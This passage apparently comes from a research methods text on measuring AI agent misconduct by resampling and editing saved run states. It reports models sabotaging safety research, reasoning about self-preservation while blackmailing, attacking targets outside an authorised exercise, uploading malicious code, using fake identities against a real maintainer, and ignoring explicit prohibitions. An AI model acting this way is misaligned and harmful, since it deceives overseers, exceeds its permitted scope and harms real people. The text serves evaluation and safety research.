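The 60% is correct as a conditional rate, because the note and the lost picture are part of the state, but it is not the overall rate. Only 0.1% of complete runs contain a first overwritten picture. Even if another warning later appears in all of those runs, only 0.06% of complete runs will contain a second overwritten picture, so 60% would be too high by a factor of 1,000.

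Continuation rates can also rank two agents in the wrong order. Suppose agent A begins overwriting in one of 1,000 runs and continues in 50% of branches, while agent B begins in one of 10,000 and continues in 90%. A overwrites a second picture more than five times as often as B (0.05% of runs against 0.009%), despite its lower continuation rate.

### UK AISI's sabotage tests

In 2026 UK AISI measured both tendencies in models working as research agents inside an AI company. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes 297 scenarios, each requiring the model to complete a whole task without human help. The scenarios differ in the purpose of the research, its methods, and whether it threatens the tested model's continued operation.

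The model started from the beginning in one test and, in the other, continued from a prefix whose reasoning and actions already showed an attempt to sabotage the research. The prefixes came from sabotaged runs that a separate model wrote and UK AISI cut off at various points. Graders, with human review, judged whether the tested model exposed and corrected the sabotage or actively continued it.

| Model | Sabotage when starting from the beginning | Active continuation of sabotage |
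|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | None found | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None found | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None found | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None found | 0% |

The zeros in the first column don't rule out rare sabotage. If there had been one run for each of the 297 scenarios, the 3/n rule would still allow a sabotage rate of up to about 1%. All four models could also tell the scenarios from real use when asked, so they may have behaved better than usual.

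The 7% is hard to connect to an overall rate because nobody knows how often Mythos Preview would reach such a state by itself. UK AISI gives two reasons for measuring it anyway. First, a company may let one model take over a task from another, and would want the second model to correct what the first did wrong. Second, models that readily continue sabotage may be more likely to start it in untested situations, although UK AISI considers this link unclear.

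The continuation test also showed a difference between models that the other test could not. When the prefix contained reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued it, the model reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI does not know the cause.

### Taking over a run that has gone wrong

Models' behaviour can differ much more between starting a run and continuing one than it did in the sabotage tests. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated stock market in which the system prompt tells the agent to maximise profit, while other messages press it to favour companies with low emissions. When they started from the beginning, all the newer models kept to the profit goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. The same models then took over a run in which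 the older GPT-4o-mini had given in to the pressure. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash also favoured low-emission companies, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the profit goal. All the models continued the same GPT-4o-mini run, so the experiment tested only one inherited state.

In a related test, some models spent new money on profitable stocks but kept the low-emission stocks that GPT-4o-mini had bought. The score covers everything the agent owns, so part of a bad score came from purchases made before the branch point. Menon and colleagues still count this as a failure, because the prompt required the agent to use its entire budget for the goal. A tester who wants to measure new misconduct should score only the actions after the branch point.

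*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) varied the amount of earlier misconduct. Each of its 100 scenarios lists three previous actions and offers two safe and two harmful next steps. In one scenario, the agent has joined a private chat to find leaked exam questions, paid for them and studied from them, and can now either report the leak or keep using it. When all three previous actions were harmful and the prompt was neutral, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never chose a harmful step, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose one in 76% of scenarios. When the prompt also told the models to stay consistent with the earlier strategy, Sonnet, Opus and GPT-5.5 chose a harmful step in 91% to 98% of scenarios.

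With that added sentence but only safe previous actions, no model chose a harmful step in more than 8% of scenarios. A single harmful previous action raised Gemini's rate from 4% to 100%. Sonnet 4.6 reached 44% after one harmful action and 98% after two. GPT-5.5 stayed at 3% or below after one but reached 76% after two. A tester who always used the same number of harmful actions could therefore find a large difference between these models or almost none, depending on the number chosen. The exact rates may not apply to working agents, because the models picked from a short list with their reasoning switched off. Changing the order of the list alone lowered Gemini's rate under the neutral prompt from 76% to 47%.

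Models can also repeat innocent mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running total over many turns and replaced some of their earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The control was an error-free history of the same length, so length cannot explain the difference. Larger models were still affected, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong.

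### How quickly a reminder loses its effect

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 continued its attack mainly because it was already attacking. Near points where the model had taken harmful actions, the investigators inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. They varied the number of model turns between this reminder and the action they resampled.

| Position of the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
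|---|---|
| No reminder | 0% |
| Last in the text | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it examined in depth. Distance alone could explain part of the effect, since a model may give less weight to any instruction once it is no longer the latest message. Putting harmless turns after the reminder would separate the two explanations.

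The investigators inserted the reminder into a finished run, so Mythos 5 had written the later turns without seeing it. With three turns after the reminder, the model reads a history in which it received a clear prohibition and ignored it three times. The 40% applies to that state, so it does not mean that a reminder during a live run would fail 60% of the time. If the rates in the table also held in live runs, 10% of runs would continue past the reminder, and only about 2.5% (0.10 × 0.45 × 0.55) would reach that state. The real figure could differ, because a model that had read the reminder and carried on would probably have written some justification, which these prefixes lack.

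### The same evidence in and out of context

A long prefix can also change how a model interprets new evidence. Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident, on its own, to fresh instances of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The instances judged that 79% of the results likely came from a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated new evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It described the results as part of a simulation for 72% of actions and did not address the question for 27%.

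The gap was smaller for the internal research model. Fresh instances read 66% of the evidence as real, compared with 31% in the original run. That comparison covers only the period when the model was trying to work out whether the internet was real, so it had more reason than Mythos 5 to comment on the evidence.

A small part of the gap for Mythos 5 comes from the method, because the fresh instances answered a direct question while the original run shows only what the model chose to mention. Excluding the actions where the model did not address the question raises its figure only from 1.1% to about 1.5%. A more serious complication is that Mythos 5 was falsely told in the task prompt that it had no internet access, while the fresh instances judged each result without the preceding text. Some of the gap may reflect trust in that false instruction rather than a bias that grew during the run.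 Showing the fresh instances the prompt along with each result would test this.

The prompt does not seem to be the whole explanation, because the answers to follow-up questions changed while the prompt stayed the same. Investigators asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging that they might peaked at about 88% shortly after the model had committed to uploading the malicious package. It then stayed around 60% until about action 170 and dropped to about 15% by action 250. A tester who asked only at action 250 would have concluded that the model hardly recognised the risk.

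### Prefixes written by another model

Testers often take prefixes from another model, as UK AISI did, because the tested model rarely produces serious misconduct itself. The tested model may then react to the unfamiliar text as well as to the situation. In blackmail experiments, Macar and colleagues found that inserting handwritten sentences or sentences from other models had almost no effect on the outcome, while replacement sentences the model itself generated at the same point sometimes removed the blackmail entirely. The models often ignored the inserted sentences or soon reversed them, which they attribute to error correction. A prefix from another model could therefore make the tested model look less inclined to continue misconduct than it is.

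It is difficult to tell whether a model has recognised text it did not write or merely dislikes what the text says. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, reduced this problem by using trivial preferences, such as whether a model prefers independent or big-budget video games. They found each model's stable preference and inserted text into its response that favoured the other option. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never disowned text it had written itself.

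Models also returned to their usual preference without identifying the insertion. Across models and types of insertion, returning to the preference and identifying the insertion were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08). Models seldom mentioned altered text when they were only asked to continue a conversation. Searching branches for complaints about the prefix will therefore miss most of its influence.

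When a prefix contained serious misconduct, Opus 4.5 denied writing it in 88% of cases. Wang and colleagues had no examples of such misconduct by Opus 4.5, so they could not check how often it would deny writing a prefix that contained its own. Opus 4.6 denied writing most of its own successful coding runs. Some models also relied on accidental clues. The test software had added hidden formatting tags to messages from GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence, and its answers changed when they were removed. A tester can avoid this clue by inspecting the raw request before sampling.

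Text the model did not write can affect the branches even if the model never comments on it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found that the entropy of a model's next token was three to four times higher when it was reading other text than when it was continuing its own. The difference was nearly absent in models with about two billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. The higher entropy after a prefix from another source could make a rare action more or less common in the branches.

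A model's own prefix can also keep it pursuing a goal after its instructions change. Menon and colleagues let models pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the system prompt to tell them to reduce emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched goals immediately.

Anthropic's replays show how much a result can depend on the choice of prefix. Nine models continued the three main incidents for one turn, starting just before a harmful action. Claude Opus 5 avoided the harmful action in every branch from the Mythos 5 incident, about half of those from the Opus 4.7 incident, and almost none from the internal research model's incident, so no single figure from these replays would describe its behaviour well.

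In each incident, the model that wrote the prefix was the least likely to hold back, or close to it. This may be because models continue their own text more readily. But the investigators studied these runs because those models had attacked, so the same pattern could appear even if authorship had no effect.

### Separating the prefix from the model

Investigators can test whether earlier harm explains later harm by branching from earlier points and plotting the rate of harmful behavior against the branch point. If the rate is already high before the first harmful action, earlier harm cannot be the whole explanation. Anthropic branched from action 58 of the Mythos 5 incident, when the model had reached the internet but had not yet done anything harmful. The model acted outside the exercise within five turns in roughly 74% to 89% of branches, depending on what evidence the investigators had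 added. Earlier harm therefore cannot explain why it did so, although its earlier plans and its discovery of internet access may have contributed.

In runs chosen because they ended in misconduct, the conditional rate of misconduct tends to rise as the event gets closer, so a rising curve alone does not show that earlier misconduct makes later misconduct more likely. The tester also needs comparison prefixes of similar length from runs without misconduct, like the error-free histories that Sinha and colleagues used.

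Complete runs provide another check because they show how often the model reaches the branch point unaided. Suppose 300 complete runs contain no sabotage, and the model continues sabotage in 7% of branches. The 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 1% on how often the model begins sabotage, so it would both begin and continue sabotage in at most about 0.07% of runs. This calculation assumes that the prefixes resemble sabotage the model would begin itself.

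Anthropic also ran simulated hacking exercises in which each model started from the beginning. Opus 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 31% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. These percentages are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce, because an auditor model was trying to provoke such actions. The exercises still show that Opus 5 can begin serious misconduct without inheriting another model's actions, which the replays could not establish.

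Where possible, the prefixes should come from the model under test. A tester can search that model's complete runs for rare cases or use multilevel splitting to reach more of them. If two models both produce suitable prefixes, each can continue its own and the other's. Suppose models A and B each continue misconduct in 20% of branches from their own prefixes and 8% of branches from the other's. A test using only A's prefixes would make A look much worse than B, although the two models behave alike once authorship is taken into account.

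The tester can also replace the prefix with a neutral summary of the same facts and leave the environment unchanged. If this reduced repeat overwriting in the photo task from 60% to 5%, most of the effect would come from the agent's earlier words and actions rather than from the situation they had created. The summary also means that the model reads a description of those actions instead of a record of its own behaviour.

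That change can have a large effect. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview eight pieces of harmful financial or sports advice, either as previous assistant answers or as documents to consult, and then asked it about other topics. Misaligned answers were 30 to 32 percentage points more common after the assistant answers and stayed below 1% after the documents. Several other models showed no gap, so a result from this check on one model may not apply to another.

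A neutral summary of an agent's history must still report any errors left in the environment. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, saved the states of agents that had entered a wrong value while filling in a grid. They edited the history, left the wrong value in the environment, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue. They measured the share of the next few unfinished entries, usually including the wrong one, that ended up correct.

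A note that identified the error and supplied the correct value raised this share to 66%, compared with 51% after an uninformative note of the same length. When the history instead showed the agent entering the correct value, the share fell from 50% to 44%. Other models had written all the original histories, and the experiment measured task success rather than misconduct. Still, it shows that a summary can change an agent's behaviour by misdescribing the environment. In the photo task, the summary should state that a new file replaced an old picture and omit the agent's claim that duplicates are safe to replace.

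## Editing a state to find what caused an action

An agent that overwrites a picture in the photo task may explain that the user told it not to ask questions, but a model can give a reason that had no effect on its action. An investigator can check whether the instruction affected the action by comparing branches with and without it. In this task, the instruction raised the rate of overwriting from 2% to 12%.

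With m branches from each version, the standard error of the difference is

√((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / m)

With 100 branches per version, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval for the effect runs from about 3 to 17 points. Detecting small effects on rare events requires far more branches. For example, an investigator needs about 2,300 branches per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that an edit halves the rate from 2% to 1%. Most published experiments therefore use states in which the action is already common, such as the moments before a harmful action in a real incident.

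### What makes the comparison fair

The two versions of the state should differ only in the factor being tested. The unedited state is the usual control, but if the edit adds text, the investigator also needs a control with a neutral addition of about the same length, because any added text may change what the agent does. All versions need the same simulator, maximum branch length and grader, and the investigator should hide from the grader which version a branch came from.

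An edit should also produce a state that the agent could have reached. If the investigator deletes the warning about the duplicate name but leaves the agent's reasoning about it, the agent may react to the contradiction instead of the missing warning.

The difference between two versions' rates is usually more reliable than either rate, because errors that affect both partly cancel. Suppose the true rates are 2% and 12%, and the grader wrongly reports an overwritten picture in 3% of harmless branches. The measured rates are then 4.9% and 14.6%. The lower rate is more than twice its true value, but the difference is 9.7 points, close to the true 10.

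Errors do not cancel when they change how the agent responds to the edit. If the agent has already recognised that its tools are simulated, adding evidence that they are real may have no effect, although the same evidence might stop the agent if it were using the real internet.

An edit can also miss a real cause when another cause is enough to produce the same action. Suppose the agent's plan contains a note that duplicates are safe to replace, and either the note or the user's instruction alone would raise the rate of overwriting from 2% to 12%. Deleting only one of them would leave the rate at 12%, so neither would seem to matter. The rate would fall to 2% only if the investigator deleted both.

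### Resampling single sentences of reasoning

Macar and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on the blackmail scenario, in which a model discovers an affair and can threaten to reveal it. They collected 20 reasoning traces that ended in blackmail from each of four models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. A grader sorted the outcomes into six categories, from explicit blackmail to accepting the situation.

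The basic measure follows earlier work on reasoning steps by Bogdan and colleagues (2025). For each sentence:

1. The researchers cut the reasoning just before the sentence and let the model continue 100 times.
2. They keep the continuations whose first sentence has a clearly different meaning from the original.
3. They compare the outcomes of these continuations with the outcomes when the original sentence is present.

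They summarise the comparison with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

importance = Σ p_without(a) × ln(p_without(a) / p_with(a)), summed over the outcomes a

It is zero if every outcome is equally common with and without the sentence.

By this measure, all kinds of sentences seemed about equally important. But a model can drop an idea and then write it again two sentences later, so continuations meant to omit the idea often still contain it. Macar and colleagues therefore removed the idea each time it came back and counted how many removals it took before the idea stopped reappearing, a count they call the sentence's *resilience*. They then measured importance again, using only continuations in which the idea never reappeared.

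Sentences about self-preservation, such as the claim that the model's survival takes precedence over ethics, were the easiest to remove. They usually did not reappear after one to four removals, and their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003. If half of the branches ended in blackmail, this would correspond to a change of roughly two to four percentage points in the blackmail rate. Sentences that formed a plan to blackmail were harder to remove and had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival are mostly justifications for a decision that comes from noticing the leverage and making a plan.

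The stricter measure has its own weakness, because it selects continuations by what the model writes later. A model that is going to blackmail someone will usually write down a plan first. Keeping only the continuations without a plan therefore removes much of the blackmail, even if the original sentence had no influence on whether the model formed a plan. This could exaggerate the importance of planning sentences. The problem matters less for the self-preservation result, since the same selection left almost no difference there.

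The finding also applies only to what the models wrote. A model could be disposed to protect itself without saying so, and deleting statements about self-preservation from its text would not remove that disposition.

### Inserted sentences and sentences the model generates

A tester could write a sentence of doubt and insert it into a model's reasoning to steer it away from blackmail. Macar and colleagues compared inserted sentences that were handwritten, taken from other models, or written by the same model in a different run. The sentences expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns, pointed out consequences or alternatives, or told the model to pause or question itself. For comparison, they also let the model generate many possible next sentences at the same point and chose those with the intended meaning.

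Only the generated sentences had a large effect on the rate of blackmail. Even sentences by the same model had little effect if they came from another run. The effect seems to depend on whether the sentence fits the reasoning before it, not only on which model wrote it.

The researchers also checked the text immediately around each sentence for a change of plan.

| Source of the sentence | No effect on the nearby reasoning | Nearby reasoning changes plan |
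|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% |
| Same model, different run | 27.6% | 62.0% |
| Generated at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% |

In the remaining cases, the models only acknowledged the sentence. The models changed plans almost as often after inserted sentences as after generated ones, but the final outcomes differed much more between the two. The models must often have returned to their original plan later, so an investigator who reads only the next few lines would overestimate the effect of an inserted sentence.

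Letting the model generate the sentence keeps the edited state within what the model could have produced, but it can take many samples. If the model expresses doubt at a given point in one of 1,000 samples, the tester needs about 1,000 samples to find one suitable sentence. The result describes what happens in the rare cases where the model itself expresses doubt, not what would happen if a developer added a warning to the prompt, because the model would read the warning as text from someone else.

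### Influences the reasoning does not mention

Editing single sentences can also miss an influence that is spread over the whole text. Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. They selected 40 questions where the hint raised the rate of the wrong answer by at least ten percentage points. For each, they picked a piece of reasoning that ended in the wrong answer without mentioning the hint.

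They then removed the hint from the question, kept the first few sentences of the reasoning, and sampled 100 answers. They repeated this with one more sentence each time. The more of the reasoning they kept, the more often the model gave the wrong answer, even though the hint was gone. The rate usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. The hint had apparently influenced many small choices, including whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a second thought, was 30% less common in reasoning written with the hint.

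For an agent, a false statement in the task prompt could work the same way. Removing it at action 200 would test only its remaining direct effect, because the agent's earlier reasoning would still reflect it. To measure the whole effect, the tester has to remove the statement before the first action and rerun the task.

In a second experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to invite a job applicant to an interview. The researchers generated 500 pieces of reasoning for each version of a résumé, resampled once from every sentence, and grouped sentences with similar meanings. They measured each group's effect as the average change in the share of invitations from just before a sentence in the group to just after it. Sentences that called the applicant overqualified strongly shifted decisions towards rejection. Using many pieces of reasoning with few branches from each shows which kinds of sentences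 tend to matter across many decisions, but not which sentence caused a particular one.

### Realism cues in the PyPI incident

In the incident in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package, the model repeatedly wrote that the internet it had reached was simulated. If it had attacked because of that belief, evidence that the internet was real should have made it stop. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) tested this by editing the tool results at two points and resampling five turns from each. The points were action 58, when the model was still exploring the systems it could reach, and action 67, when it was about to commit to the upload. One version added signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details, another added signs of a simulation, and a third was the unedited control.

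The edits changed what the model wrote. In about 11% of the control branches, it noted at action 67 that the target might be real. It did so in about 88% of the branches with signs of a real system and almost none of those with signs of a simulation. But it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of branches with every version. In one branch, it wrote that the system looked real, or like a very complete simulation, and that it would proceed regardless.

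The cues changed the model's words far more than its actions, though they could still have had a moderate effect on behaviour. With 100 branches per version and a rate near 45%, the 95% interval for the difference between versions would extend about 14 percentage points in each direction.

The investigators also added a question to the branches, before the model committed to the plan, about whether its actions might affect real people or systems. Across both branch points combined, the model acknowledged that they might in 10% of the control branches, 17% of those with signs of a real system and 3% of those with signs of a simulation. The uncertainty was large, and the intervals for the control and real-system branches overlapped. The model can evidently note that a target may be real without acknowledging possible harm, so an investigator who asked only one of these questions would reach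 very different conclusions about the model's beliefs depending on which one they asked.

A stronger edit did change the model's actions. When the investigators added a line to a tool result stating that the other machine was a live host on the public internet and not a replica, the model never continued towards the upload by its original route. In 22% of branches, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

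This line was stronger than the other cues and also different in kind. Network software doesn't usually report that a machine is not a replica, so the model may have treated the line as a message from the people running the exercise. The experiment shows that such a statement can make the model abandon its original route, but not how much ordinary evidence the model would need to conclude by itself that the machine was not a replica. Anthropic found it concerning that only unambiguous evidence stopped the model from following that route.

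Opus 4.7 had correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model continued much less often. The edits therefore suggest different remedies for the two incidents. Clearer rules about permitted targets might have stopped Opus 4.7, while Mythos 5 continued despite evidence that its own written reasoning treated as relevant.

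### The internal model that stopped

An internal research model stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name, but it seldom stopped again when investigators replayed it from the same state. They edited that state to find out what the stopping depended on.

| Version of the state | Replays in which the model stopped within ten actions |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 5.5% |
| Company name or other details made to look fake | 0% |
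| Neutral statement at the start of the reasoning | 14% |
| Statement that the internet is simulated | 0% |
| Statement that the target is real | 100% |

The neutral statement is a useful second control because adding any statement to the reasoning may itself raise the stopping rate. The fair comparison for the last two rows is therefore the neutral statement's 14%, not the unedited state's 5.5%. The effects are large against either baseline. The drop from 5.5% to zero after the name change is harder to interpret, since 50 replays of the unedited state would contain no stops about 6% of the time.

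Inserted sentences controlled this model's behaviour almost completely, although they had little effect in the blackmail experiments. A likely reason is that the blackmail sentences raised doubts the model could dismiss, while these asserted the fact that the decision depended on. The insertions show what the model does once its reasoning contains that conclusion, but not how often it would reach the conclusion on its own.

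To measure that, the researchers replayed the earlier part of the run where the model had tested whether the internet was real. In 75% of replays, it wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. When the researchers gave it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it never attacked the real targets, but it always started searching for simulated ones.

In another edit, the new instructions said that the model could end a broken task with a specific command, without penalty, if it gave a valid reason. In replays from the point where its original target had gone down, the model always abandoned the task within four turns. In replays from the later point where it had tested the internet, it did so within ten turns 40% of the time. The edit combined a command, permission to use it and a promise of no penalty. A developer can adopt all three together, but would need separate edits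 to learn which of them mattered.

### The effect of cutting branches short

Whether 5.5% is alarming depends on what would have happened after the tenth action. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the share of branches that stop within 100 actions would be

1 − (1 − 0.055)^10 ≈ 43%

At the other extreme, something early in each branch determines whether it ever stops. The same 5.5% of branches would then stop within ten actions, and the rest would never stop.

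Many cases lie in between. Suppose in 11% of branches, the model soon writes a note to check who owns its targets. These branches then have a 50% chance of stopping in every ten actions, and the other 89% never stop. Again 5.5% of all branches stop within the first ten actions, but only 11% stop within 100.

Longer replays could distinguish these possibilities. Out of 400 branches, about 22 would stop in the first ten actions. If the stretches are independent, about 21 of the remaining 378 would stop in the next ten actions, and about 20 in the ten after that. In the example with the note, those numbers would be 11 and then 5 or 6. The tester only has to continue the branches that have not yet stopped.

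Short branches can also exaggerate the effect of an edit. If a warning makes an agent wait 15 actions before attacking, a ten-action branch cannot distinguish the delay from a permanent change. The Mythos 5 replays lasted five turns, but the model needed more than 1,300 actions to get from its decision to the published package. The replays measure whether the model begins a harmful course of action, but they cannot show whether a model that abandoned it after the unambiguous statement would have resumed it later.

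A limit can also affect some models more than others. Järviniemi and colleagues did not use compaction in the 100 simulated hacking scenarios, and Opus 4.8 wrote so much reasoning that it ran out of space before reaching the turn limit in 153 of 200 runs. Opus 5 did so in only six of 500. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of its runs and went on to influence a human reviewer in 6%, while other models' rates for these two stages were closer together. Järviniemi and colleagues think Opus 4.8's rates could have been higher in longer runs.

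A tester can reduce this problem by reporting the rate after every few actions instead of only at the end. If the rate is still rising at the limit, the final figure is a lower bound on the rate for longer branches. But the simulator has more chances to make mistakes in longer branches.

### Editing the summary in UK AISI's incident

In their October 2026 replays of the UK AISI incident, Järviniemi and colleagues wanted to know how much evidence Mythos 5 would need to leave the software project's maintainer alone. They edited the compaction summary from which the replays began, rather than changing hundreds of earlier messages. A fact added to the summary represents something the model could have learned at any earlier point.

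They wrote 16 clarifications. Some corrected the facts, for example by stating that the model was on the live public internet. Others pointed out that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets, that an attack would affect real people, or that it would not help solve the exercise. Several removed details that Mythos 5 had cited as evidence that the maintainer was simulated.

Each model received summaries with 0 to 16 clarifications, in steps of two. There were 25 replays at each of the nine levels, or 225 per model, and each was limited to 50 turns. At the levels between 0 and 16, the researchers chose compatible clarifications at random. The results therefore show the effect of the number of clarifications, but not which ones mattered most.

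With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. By the 3/n rule, the true chance that it would stop with all 16 could still be as high as 12%.

The removed details included facts that Mythos 5 had used to justify its conclusion, such as a file in the project that contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also use. If those facts had caused the attack, removing them should have reduced it. As in the blackmail experiments, the reasons the model gave do not seem to have caused its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let a model finish its task, but say their evidence for that cause is indirect.

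In the 25 replays with all the clarifications, the researchers also asked Mythos 5 after every turn whether the maintainer was real. As the attack progressed, the model answered more often that the maintainer was simulated. New evidence does not explain this change. A grader that read only the tool calls and results judged that the new evidence counted against a connection with the exercise in 18 replays, for a connection in one, and neither way in six.

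Finally, the researchers added a section explicitly ordering the model not to attack the maintainer and to undo what it had already done. The model still attacked in three of 25 replays, compared with all 25 without the order. This is a large effect, but the 95% interval for the attack rate with the order runs from about 3% to 31%, so the experiment gives only a rough estimate of how often such an order would fail.

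### Why similar statements had different effects

In the PyPI incident, Anthropic stopped the original route with one line stating that the internet was real. The clarifications in UK AISI's replays included a similar statement but did not have this effect. There are at least three possible reasons for the difference.

One difference is where the text appeared. Anthropic's line was in the latest tool result, and Anthropic's experiment with scope reminders had already shown that a statement loses much of its effect within a few turns. In UK AISI's summary, the clarifications were scattered through a long text, while the order not to attack came at the very end, so its position may explain some of its success.

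The edited summary also contradicted itself, because it still listed the attack among the model's ranked next steps while the clarifications described the target as a real person outside the exercise. A model given the clarifications earlier might have written a different plan. Mythos 5 noticed the conflict in at least one replay and reasoned about it. Removing the attack from the list but keeping the clarifications would show whether the model was following its old plan or would choose the attack again.

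The two studies also defined the event differently. Anthropic checked whether the model continued by a particular route within five turns. Järviniemi and colleagues counted completed attacks, attempted attacks and preparations over as many as 50 turns, which gave the model more time and more ways to meet the definition. Applying both definitions to the same branches would remove this difference without new sampling.

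### Two assessments of the same incident

*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which Anthropic published on the same day as UK AISI's assessment, reports that Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of UK AISI's 43 runs. That is 21% of complete runs under those conditions, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 36%. The rate of 25 out of 25 in the replays does not conflict with this, because the replays started from a state taken from one of those nine runs.

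The assessments also differ in scope. Anthropic examined the most serious run in depth and then the other eight. UK AISI concentrated on the most serious run but replayed it with ten models, including some from OpenAI. Across all models and levels of clarification, 42% of the replays continued the attack.

In the main comparison, six of the seven models frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. This result depends on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. The question did not affect the measured behaviour, because the researchers asked it in separate branches.

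The two bodies largely agree about Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found it the most aggressive model they tested. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". Their findings are not fully independent, because the two teams shared and discussed them while they worked. Both have arranged for METR, an independent evaluator, to review incidents they investigated.

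The replays begin before the model submitted its code, so the prefix does not include the real maintainer's later objections. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the model telling the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair". In a replay, the simulator would have to write any such warning, and the model's response would depend on how convincing the warning was.

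Järviniemi and colleagues list other limits. All their evidence comes from hacking exercises and may not apply to other kinds of work. They rely on the models' reasoning and answers, which they cannot verify, and the models sometimes suspected that the environment was simulated. Anthropic states similar limits for its September replays. Its edits and simulated tool results could not reproduce the original environment perfectly, and some of the misbehaviour may have carried over from the prefix.

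Anthropic also trusts models' reasoning and their answers to questions more than resampling, because researchers have more experience interpreting the first two and resampling is sensitive to details of the set-up. The experiments give some reason to doubt this ranking. In the blackmail scenario and both Mythos 5 incidents, resampling showed that a model's stated reasons had little measurable effect on its actions. Researchers could not have learned this by reading the model's reasoning.

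XenoSpectrum describes the main disagreement as whether newer Claude models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. In the 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. The possibility of an alignment test appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs and much more often in the newer models' reasoning, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

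Sentence resampling could help settle this. A tester would find the places where a newer model first writes that it may be in an alignment test, have the model generate other sentences there, and compare attack rates with and without the stated suspicion. If attacks were more common without it, recognising the test would explain at least part of the improvement. If they stayed rare, that would support better training as the explanation, but less strongly, because the model might still recognise the test without writing it down.
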